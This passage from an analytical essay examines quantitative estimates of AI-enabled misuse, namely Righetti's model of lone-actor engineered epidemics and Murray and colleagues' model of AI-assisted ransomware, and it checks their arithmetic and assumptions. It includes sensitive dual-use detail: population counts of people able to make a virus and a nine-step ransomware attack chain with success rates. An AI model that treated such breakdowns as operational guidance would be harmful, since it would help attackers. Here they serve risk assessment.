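Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga evaluated each bet as if the other didn't exist. Someone who knows she will be offered B should consider it when deciding whether to take A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that for this reason his argument doesn't work against the worst-case rule. A person who follows the rule can see that if she takes A, she will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and get nothing, so she takes both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

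But Elga pointed out that the worst-case rule can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. Before the informant speaks, the analyst puts the chance that the gang has the model at 50%, so a $40 ticket that pays $100 if it does has an expected profit of $10. Once he speaks, whatever he says, her range widens to 0–100%, the ticket's lowest expected value falls to a $40 loss, and she won't buy it. She would therefore pay up to $10 to keep him quiet until she has bought the ticket. A regulator that followed the rule strictly could likewise have a reason to turn down a free intelligence briefing.

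Elga's original argument is weak against using ranges for misuse, because decisions about misuse rarely resemble his bets. He assumed that both bets concern the same event, that the payoffs are known and that nothing changes between them. A regulator that approves a model in spring and considers a vaccine stockpile in autumn will have seen new models and perhaps new attacks by then, and either decision may change what attackers do. The regulator can still make a similar mistake if two departments each reject a measure when taking both would have been worthwhile. Reviewing related measures together would prevent some of these mistakes without requiring a single probability.

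### Wide ranges and the worst case

Some rules for imprecise probabilities allow any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. In the release example, they would allow both full and restricted release. Critics call this paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that sometimes neither option is better on the evidence, and that a theory should be able to represent this. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the regulator still has to answer the company's application. It would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether it can reverse the decision later, and should say so.

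The worst-case rule avoids paralysis by making the decision depend heavily on the top of the range. Suppose the harm in the release example were an epidemic costing $10 trillion instead of an attack costing $10 billion. The regulator would then restrict the model whenever the top of the range was above about 1 in 27,000 a year. Minimax regret would be only slightly more permissive, with a limit of roughly 1 in 13,000 if the bottom of the range were close to zero. No record of past attacks is long enough to rule out a chance that small, so both rules would nearly always favour restriction.

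This could be the right decision, but the regulator would reach it because the evidence can't rule out an enormous loss, and would decide the same way about nearly every capable model. The result also depends on which dangers the regulator includes. If restricting the model could delay a vaccine against a natural epidemic, restriction also has a terrible worst case. The regulator would then have to compare two upper limits on rare events, neither of which it can estimate well.

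## Estimates for an engineered epidemic, which has no precedent

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic in a given year. Righetti counts a group of up to five people as a lone actor if no state or terrorist organisation directs them, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

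He puts the chance at 0.15% a year without further progress in AI and at about 1% in his AI scenario. That scenario assumes that in a trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza, that security specialists rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory, and that nobody has added safeguards.

### Six factors

Righetti multiplies six factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. Where the table has two values, the second is for the AI scenario.

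| Factor | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would also get past practical obstacles and the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
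| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The first and last factors, the number of people and the number of deaths, have the best evidence. Righetti estimated the first by scaling up US degree statistics and the last from the history of natural epidemics. Specialists' estimates of how many people could make a virus differ by several orders of magnitude.

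For the third factor, he looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed. Of 23 large heists, 18 succeeded, while only two of 32 plots against US presidents even injured the target. One of his tables labels the resulting percentages as the share of people who would be caught, but he uses them as success rates.

The 20% chance of an epidemic comes from three judgments, of 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 16%. Righetti relied heavily on private conversations here and left out some of his reasoning because it is sensitive, though he offers to share more with some decision-makers. That is sensible, but if a government restricted a company's model because of this estimate, the company couldn't check the reasoning he left out. Narayanan and Kapoor demand that officials explain the probabilities they act on, which is hard to do for biological attacks.

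In the model, 89,000 people could carry out an attack today, and 981,000 could in the AI scenario. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the added people belong to groups in which a smaller share would try. People with biology doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but, based on the table's figures, account for about three quarters of the present risk. In the AI scenario their share of the risk falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%.

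### Central values that don't multiply

Righetti gives a range for each factor as well as a central value. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The 0.15% is the median of the results, and 90% of them lie between 0.02% and 1.4%. In the AI scenario the median is 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%.

Multiplying the central values for each group and adding the three products gives 0.16% a year at present and 1.1% in the AI scenario, close to Righetti's figures. But the same calculation gives 4,100 deaths a year at present and 28,000 in the AI scenario, about twice the 2,000 and 14,000 he reports.

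The discrepancy arises mainly because some of the central values are medians and others are closer to means. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the possible values follow a lognormal curve, a skewed shape he often uses, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics raise the mean. His central value of 2.5 million is close to that mean. For intent among biology doctorates, the range is 0.03 to 3 per million, and his central value of 0.3 is the median. The mean would be about 0.8. Multiplying medians by means gives neither the median nor the mean of the result. Using the median of 1 million deaths per epidemic instead gives products of 1,600 and 11,000 deaths a year, much closer to the simulated figures.

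A single probability should be the mean of the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. If an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, her degree of belief that one will happen that year should be 1%. Righetti's headline figures are medians. If his results follow a lognormal curve, the means are roughly 0.35% at present and 2.6% in the AI scenario.

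The gap is larger for deaths. Righetti calls 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but these are medians too, and the means would be about four times as high. He values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at roughly $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. If he used the means, the figure would be over $400 billion.

### How many people would try

Intent is the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody knows how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti counts a person as having intent if they spend at least a month in a given year trying to start one. He used four kinds of evidence to estimate how common this is.

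One database of attempts to get unconventional weapons lists 13 individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of them apparently had degrees. Among 21 million graduates over 30 years, that is about one graduate in 100 million a year, or 0.01 per million.

He also compared epidemic terrorism with other rare violence and judged it about as common as plots to assassinate US presidents. His main text gives the rate of these plots as 32 per 400 million people per year, or about 0.1 per million, but his appendix gives it as one per 400 million. The appendix is right, because there were 32 plots in about 14 billion person-years (some 175 million adults over nearly 80 years). The main text's rate is therefore about 30 times too high.

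In a third method, Righetti estimated how many Americans hold views that could justify mass death, such as wanting humanity to disappear, and how often people with other extreme views turn to violence. The median result was one attempt per 2.1 billion people a year, or about 0.0005 per million.

The fourth source, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), was a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their answers implied that about one in 100,000 people with a biology doctorate would try in a given year, with a range from one in 30,000 to one in 30 million. For non-specialists, the figure was one in 10 million. Righetti found some of the answers absurdly high and treated the survey as an upper limit.

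Righetti's appendix averages the estimates from past violence and from beliefs, and concludes that about one person in a billion would try each year, or 0.001 per million. But his model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, which is 30 times higher, and he doesn't explain the difference. The 0.03 is the geometric mean of the 0.01 from the weapons database and the mistaken 0.1 from the presidential plots, so the mistake may have raised it.

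The choice affects how much AI appears to raise the risk. If one in a billion is right for all people without a biology doctorate, and that figure still doubles in the AI scenario, the central values give a risk of 0.12% a year at present and 0.28% with AI. AI would then slightly more than double the risk instead of multiplying it by seven.

Another check is to compare the number of attempts the model implies with the number on record. At Righetti's rates, about 2.6 people a year worldwide would spend a month or more trying to make an epidemic virus, nearly all of them without the skill to succeed. The database has fewer than one case every two years, even counting everyone who sought any biological agent other than a toxin.

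Righetti argues that public records miss many plots. The United States has had about 0.3 publicly known incidents a year with the poison ricin, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. A similar undercount in the database would more than explain the gap between its figures and his rates. Police and intelligence agencies may be able to tell whether the undercount is that large, but outsiders can't.

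Righetti assumes that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely as other graduates to intend such an attack. He argues that they are more likely to have thought of one, and more likely to try because they are more likely to succeed. He also cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. Some reviewers of the model disagreed, because they expected people with technical degrees to be better off and less drawn to extremism.

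### Why intent doubles, and how much it matters

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles intent for everyone except people with biology doctorates. He reasons that more people might try if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances, an effect that Murray and colleagues left out. For people with biology doctorates, the chance of laboratory success only doubles, compared with an elevenfold rise for science graduates.

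An increase in intent is plausible, but no evidence supports a factor of two in particular. One reviewer considered raising intent but decided it was too speculative, and two others made similar comments. Without the doubling, the central values give 0.7% a year in the AI scenario instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase in risk therefore comes from an assumption that no test of an AI model could confirm. If intent in these two groups rose fivefold, the result would be 2.5% a year.

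The next table shows how the yearly chance of an epidemic changes if the intent rates are ten times too high or too low, with the other central values kept the same.

| Change to intent | At present | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Ten times lower for everyone | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| Ten times higher for everyone | 1.6% | 11% |
| Ten times lower for science graduates only | 0.13% | 0.5% |
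| Ten times higher for science graduates only | 0.44% | 7% |
| Ten times lower for biology doctorates only | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Ten times higher for biology doctorates only | 1.2% | 3.3% |

A tenfold error is quite possible, since Righetti's 90% ranges for people with doctorates and for graduates extend that far in both directions. The intent of people with biology doctorates matters most at present, but in the AI scenario the intent of science graduates matters most, and that is the estimate on which the appendix and the model differ by a factor of 30.

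Righetti's own tests show the same interaction between ability and intent. Raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their intent to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both puts it above 100,000.

### What other people estimated

Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The table shows their medians beside Righetti's, with the 90% ranges in brackets.

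| | At present | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The ranges in the table also use the median reviewer's low and high values, so they don't show that, for several factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

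Williams and colleagues surveyed people who had not seen Righetti's estimates, which makes the survey a better check, although Righetti helped run it and used some of its answers in his model. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. This covers accidents and every kind of attacker, which should make the figure higher than Righetti's, but the higher death toll should make it lower.

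In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the probability of an engineered epidemic at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The forecasters gave similar answers. One model could already match such a team, years before most respondents expected it.

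The median specialist in the survey put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI models also had strong protections and DNA suppliers were legally required to check their customers and orders. The specialists therefore expected these safeguards to remove about two thirds of the total risk and nearly nine tenths of the risk AI had added. They judged the safeguards together, so their answers don't show how much an AI company could achieve alone.

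A 2026 follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including 17 virologists. Its definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although AI had by then met the condition under which specialists in the earlier study had estimated 1.5%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

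The respondents then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the three main tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. These estimates do change with evidence, though one trial of novices provides little information about specialists or later models.

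Parry and colleagues also asked people what their estimates would be if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Righetti's central values imply that the risk doubles if non-specialists become five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changes. The two sets of estimates are closer on how risk grows with novices' skill than on how much AI will also increase the number of people who try.

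### Against the break-even figure

The $5 billion safeguard in the earlier example halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss, so it breaks even if that chance is 0.1% a year. Righetti's range for the present, 0.02% to 1.4%, includes values above and below 0.1%, so it doesn't show whether the safeguard is worth buying. His range for the AI scenario starts at 0.15%, so the safeguard would be worth buying anywhere in that range. The reviewers' range for the same scenario starts at the break-even point of 0.1%.

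The bottom of Righetti's AI range may be too high, though. His simulation appears to vary the three groups separately, so a low value for one is often offset by a higher value for another. At present, the lowest plausible chances of an attack by each group add up to at most 0.03% a year, but the simulated low end for all three together is 0.1%. If his method overestimates intent, it probably does so for every group at once. Dividing every group's intent by ten lowers the chance in the AI scenario to 0.11%, and a low value for any other factor would then take it below the break-even figure.

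The size of the loss matters as much. Righetti values an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths at about $23 trillion, including economic damage. For a loss of that size, the safeguard breaks even at a probability of 0.04%. With 100,000 deaths, the bottom of his range, it breaks even at about 1.1%, near the middle of the AI range.

The two ranges may also call for different safeguards. Checks on DNA orders could stop people who don't use AI, so they might be worthwhile even at the present level of risk. A safeguard on an AI model can remove only the risk that the model adds, so if the model adds none, the safeguard achieves nothing, even if the chance of an epidemic is 1.4% a year. In the AI scenario, the safeguard would have to prevent nearly 60% of the added risk to halve the total. An AI company therefore needs to know first whether its model can give the kind of help described in the scenario.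 It can test this much more directly than it can estimate how many people want to start an epidemic.

### Groups and states

Critics can object that lone actors are the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The article argues that an angry virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person.

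Righetti's model includes the angry virologist, and people with biology doctorates account for most of the present risk it estimates. But it leaves out states and groups with more than five members, so it excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

Righetti chose this narrow scope so that he could examine each factor in more depth, and because he expected AI to make the most difference to people least able to succeed today. He suggests treating his estimate as a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI systems with these abilities. But it is a lower limit only if the estimate for lone actors is not too high, which is uncertain because the intent rate is unexplained.

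States can't just be added to the table as another column, because a rate per million people wouldn't describe how they decide whether to attack. There are fewer than 200 states, and a government considering a biological attack has to think about retaliation and about its own population catching the disease. An analyst would need something closer to the models of attackers' choices that the National Research Council's reviewers proposed, but those models don't estimate how often anyone attacks.

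How much the omission matters depends on the decision. If the risk from lone actors already justifies a safeguard, counting groups and states only strengthens the case for it. But a regulator trying to show that a model is safe enough to release can't rely on an estimate that excludes groups and states, because they could account for most of the risk.

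## Estimates for AI-assisted cybercrime, which has a record

If numerical estimates of misuse work anywhere, they should work for cybercrime, because attacks are frequent and leave records. Analysts know that people want to attack, since thousands do it for a living and many try again after a failure. Victims complain to the police, security companies count break-ins, insurers pay claims, and ransomware gangs publish lists of their victims. One count that Murray and colleagues cite has about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first three months of 2025, whereas Righetti had 13 people in three decades.

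The record is very incomplete, though, because people mostly report the attacks that succeed. Murray and colleagues found very little data on failures. They did find a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, but that would mean about 160,000 attempts for each of the 3,000 or so people they think carry out such attacks. The count may well include every automated scan. An analyst has to define an attempt before calculating a success rate, and the rate changes by a factor of thousands depending on the definition.

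### From hacking tests to dollars

Murray and colleagues' method has six steps. They first combined types of attacker, target and attack, and picked nine scenarios. At one end of the range, an amateur diverts invoice payments, and at the other, a state agency steals missile designs. They then split each scenario into their four factors: attackers, attempts, chance of success and harm. In the third step, they estimated a baseline without AI, using figures mostly from before criminals had widely adopted it.

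The fourth step is to choose a measure of what an AI model can do. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Some links between these tests and the crime are weak. For example, they tied success in ransom negotiations to Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, but admit that neither benchmark suits that step well.

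In the fifth step, specialists estimate the uplift. For example, they estimate how likely a gang with full access to a model is to get into the network if a given task is the hardest the model can solve. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of task difficulty, then discussed them with the others and answered again. The nine specialists covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different security specialists, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible figures.

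The last step is a simulation like Righetti's, except that each run takes all its values from one expert, picked at random.

### Ten gangs and 2,000 attacks

In the ransomware scenario, gangs of about ten people rent their software from a larger criminal group. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website or device, copy the files, and lock the originals.

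To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with 700 "affiliates", the crews that rent ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attack companies of this size. Of those, they assumed that 40% both copy and lock files, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range from one to 40.

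They estimated the number of attempts a gang makes a year in three ways. A gang has enough working time for about 150, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together suggested 400. They settled on 200.

An attack has nine steps that can fail. The gang has to get in (60%), run its own software (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), find the valuable files (85%), spread to other machines (65%), gather the files (90%), stay in contact with its software (90%), copy the files out (85%) and lock the systems (80%). Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance of success. A success costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is about $550,000. The baseline is therefore

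10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The estimate of attempts is less reliable than it looks. The figures of 350 and 400 both assume that 10% of attacks succeed. At the 6.4% success rate used in the model, they would be about 550 and 625, both above Murray and colleagues' range of 75 to 500.

It is also unclear whether an affiliate is a person or a gang. Affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, had about three victims a year each. Murray and colleagues treat a ten-person gang as one affiliate when they count gangs, but they treat similar figures as successes per person when they estimate attempts. Two convicted LockBit members had at least four to six victims a year each, which gives some support to the per-person reading. But if three victims a year is the figure for a whole gang, the gang makes only about 50 attempts. The baseline could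 therefore be four times too high or nearly three times too low, even before considering AI.

The next table includes the effect of AI, using the simulated specialists' most likely values. The chance of success and the yearly loss come from multiplying those values. The four steps that already work at least 85% of the time are unchanged, because Murray and colleagues didn't ask about uplift for them.

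| | Without AI | With AI of autumn 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Loss per year | $102 million | About $245 million | About $560 million |

More than half of the first increase comes from a higher chance of success, although no single step improves by more than 11 percentage points. For example, the chance of getting in rises from 60% to 66%, and the chance of running software rises from 50% to 61%.

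The estimate is uncertain. With AI of autumn 2025, 90% of the simulation's results lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year. The most likely total is $103 million. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI makes no difference, because the baseline was calculated by multiplying central values. As with Righetti's figures, this method can give a total well above the simulated one.

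### Where the experts disagreed

AI as it stood in autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That may be true of a particular tool, but attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help, so the risk seems unlikely to fall for long. Murray and colleagues also note that the simulated specialists often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The results for these two scenarios may therefore reflect how Claude states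 its uncertainty more than how AI affects the attacks.

The nine human specialists disagreed far more about quantities (gangs, attempts and losses) than about the chance that each step succeeds. This is partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%. But they also disagreed about what criminals would do, which no benchmark can settle. Some expected new gangs to form around old ransomware code that anyone can download. Others replied that technical skill isn't the main obstacle, because a newcomer needs a reputation and LockBit demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought gangs would use the time they saved to attack more often, while others thought more attacks would bring more police attention.

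Some specialists were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range was 0.8 for one specialist and only 0.08 for another.

The simulated specialists' success probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large. The simulated group also gave narrower ranges and sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which makes little sense when that model can do everything the other can. One AI model played all five specialists, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

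This is partly why Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, though they think comparisons between scenarios and between steps may still help people set priorities. Even that use is doubtful when the comparisons depend on quantities, because the simulated specialists differed most from the human ones on quantities.

### Missing links and extreme losses

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues admit two gaps that probably make the totals too low. The first is that they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers. Experts can say that AI will attract more gangs on average, but when the computer draws a high success rate from an expert's range, it is no more likely to draw a high number of gangs.

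Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the number of gangs is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and each gang makes one attempt. If the success rate and the number of gangs are unrelated, the average number of successes is 1.5. If 20 gangs attack whenever the rate is 15%, and 10 whenever it is 5%, the average is 1.75, or 17% more.

Some evidence suggests that AI enables attacks by people who couldn't have managed them before. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. One case can't show how many others will follow, and newcomers may succeed less often. If they lower the average success rate, an estimate that ignores the link between the number of attackers and their success rate could be too high.

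The second gap is that the estimates may leave out rare, enormous losses. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary between attacks. If 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $0.8 million each and one spreads through a supplier and costs $1 billion, the average is $1.8 million, but a specialist who thinks about ordinary attacks will say $0.8 million. At 128 successes a year, the large attack would happen about once every eight years, so it could easily be missing from recent records. The simulation can't correct the underestimate, because it draws losses from a curve with a fixed maximum.

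This makes the total too low, as Murray and colleagues say. It may also make AI's effect look too small, depending on which attacks AI helps. If AI makes ordinary and enormous attacks more common by the same proportion, the percentage increase will be right even though the totals with and without AI are both too low.

Other simplifications push the estimate up. The cyber study leaves out any new defences that companies adopt in response to AI, and assumes that criminals can use all of a model's capabilities, with no working safeguards. The published totals are therefore not necessarily a lower limit, even though each of the two admitted gaps probably lowers them.

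### Steps or totals

Murray and colleagues also set out the case against splitting an attack into many steps. A specialist may know from experience how often gangs get into a network without knowing exactly how they do it. Asking about particular methods can leave out the ones nobody thought of. Two specialists may also have different methods in mind, so their combined answers can describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Small errors in the same direction also compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of the nine ransomware probabilities is a tenth too high, their product is 2.4 times what it should be.

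The case for splitting an estimate into steps is that smaller questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step a defender should make harder. Smaller questions also suit benchmarks, since a test of finding software flaws gives some evidence about break-ins but very little about total losses. A specialist who gives only a total has no obvious way to revise it when a model improves at one task.

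The ransomware baseline shows a problem with splitting an estimate into factors where records exist. Successful attacks are the best-recorded part of the scenario. One of the three estimates of attempts divides those successes by an assumed success rate of 10%, and the model then multiplies attempts by 6.4% to get successes again. If both rates were the same, this would return the original number, so the split adds no information to the baseline and can introduce errors.

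Murray and colleagues' own rule is not to split a step if data describe its result but not what produces it. By that rule, it would be better to take the number of successes directly from the record and use the separate steps only to estimate the proportional change due to AI. An analyst couldn't do this for an engineered epidemic, because there is no recorded total to start from.

### A network for phishing

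Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to combine different kinds of evidence about AI and cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with probabilities attached to each. In a case study of phishing, they consider how AI makes messages more convincing, helps criminals choose and research their targets, automates the work and increases the number of messages, and how it helps defenders. They aim to turn such observations into measurable variables, then recombine them into an estimate of risk.

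Such a network is attractive mainly because an analyst can update all of it when she learns one new fact. Suppose a bank's analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals have widely adopted a new AI tool. She expects fraud losses of $30 million next year if they have and $10 million if they haven't, so her forecast is $16 million. The bank then notices a jump in the number of customers who reply to fraudulent emails. She thinks such a jump is 80% likely if criminals have widely adopted the tool and 20% likely if they haven't. Updating the network raises the probability of adoption to 63% and the forecast to about $23 million.

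Murray and colleagues' model is also a Bayesian network, but a simple one, in which each step of the attack depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score. A fuller network could include the missing arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers. It would show where that judgment enters the calculation, but somebody would still have to estimate how many people attack at each level of success, and the nine specialists disagreed most on that kind of question. Jackson and colleagues offer the phishing case as a way to build a limit on risk, not as a definitive limit.

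### Checks against events

Murray and colleagues compared their ransomware baseline with real payments. They estimate that the ten gangs, which have 100 members in total, collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect $600 million worldwide. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual figure for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are reasonably close, but the comparison relies on Murray and colleagues' own guess at the number of criminals. It also covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the losses in the scenario, and doesn't test any estimate of AI's effect.

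They also tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to him. He objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a badly wrong figure, at least when it describes attacks without AI.

Neither of their two papers compares an estimate of AI's effect with later losses. They explain that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI, and that models and crime are both changing too quickly to tell which change caused which. The existing figures also vary widely for other reasons. Worldwide ransom payments fell by 36% in 2024, while AI models were improving. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from ransomware rose by about half in one year and fell by nearly half in the next. If AI raised payments by 20% in a year when they would otherwise have fallen by 36%, the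 total would still fall by 23%, and someone looking only at the total could conclude that AI had no effect.

A prediction of a large enough change could be tested despite that much noise. Murray and colleagues say that yearly figures showing no change would be strong evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold increase in losses. They also predict that once AI can solve the BountyBench tasks, each ransomware gang will carry out so many more attacks that security companies will notice. But in the simulated specialists' estimates, attempts per gang rise only from 200 to 250, which would be easy to miss.

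Narrow scenarios make the estimates harder still to check. Losses from ten-person gangs that attack mid-sized companies through software flaws are easier to estimate than losses from cybercrime as a whole, but official statistics don't usually separate out such a specific crime. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before controlled trials of AI's effect on hacking, and to use data from companies such as Google and Microsoft that see enough attacks to notice a change in a single step of an attack. The human and simulated specialists' estimates for the same scenario can differ more than tenfold, so an insurer with thousands of customers of the right size might also be able to tell from its claims which group was closer, provided it recorded how the attackers got in.

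## How accurate such estimates are and what precise numbers do to readers

Neither Righetti nor Murray and colleagues could compare their estimates of AI's effect with later attacks. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of forecasts of wars, elections and treaties, and these are the best evidence on whether anyone can put useful probabilities on other people's decisions.

### Scoring a forecast

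One forecast can't show whether an analyst judged badly or was just unlucky, so researchers score many together to check her calibration.

The Brier score measures the overall accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

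Suppose three of ten companies suffer a break-in. One forecaster gave every company a 30% chance. Another gave 60% to five companies, including the three victims, and zero to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.12, where lower is better. The second did better because it could partly tell which companies were in danger, a skill researchers call discrimination. A regulator that has set a limit of 1% a year needs calibrated estimates, while one that only wants to know which of two models is more dangerous needs only discrimination.

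### Intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011. Their average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events as the forecast would have scored 0.24. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, and forecasts closer to zero or 100% would have been more accurate.

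Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When they included these with partial marks, the score rose only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

Brown and Cox had concluded the opposite from earlier research by Tetlock, writing that experts' probabilities for what nations and political leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts they studied did better because they had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical officials, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously.

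A larger study fits that explanation. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official answered 30 to 40 questions, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

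Friedman also gave a randomly chosen group of officials two minutes of reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't get it. That is a useful gain for so little effort, but the officials still did worse than if they had always said 50%. They answered quickly, while the Canadian analysts wrote reports that colleagues reviewed. The two groups also answered different questions, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the review. Still, the comparison suggests that an estimate of misuse deserves more trust if the people who made it had to defend it than if they filled in a form.

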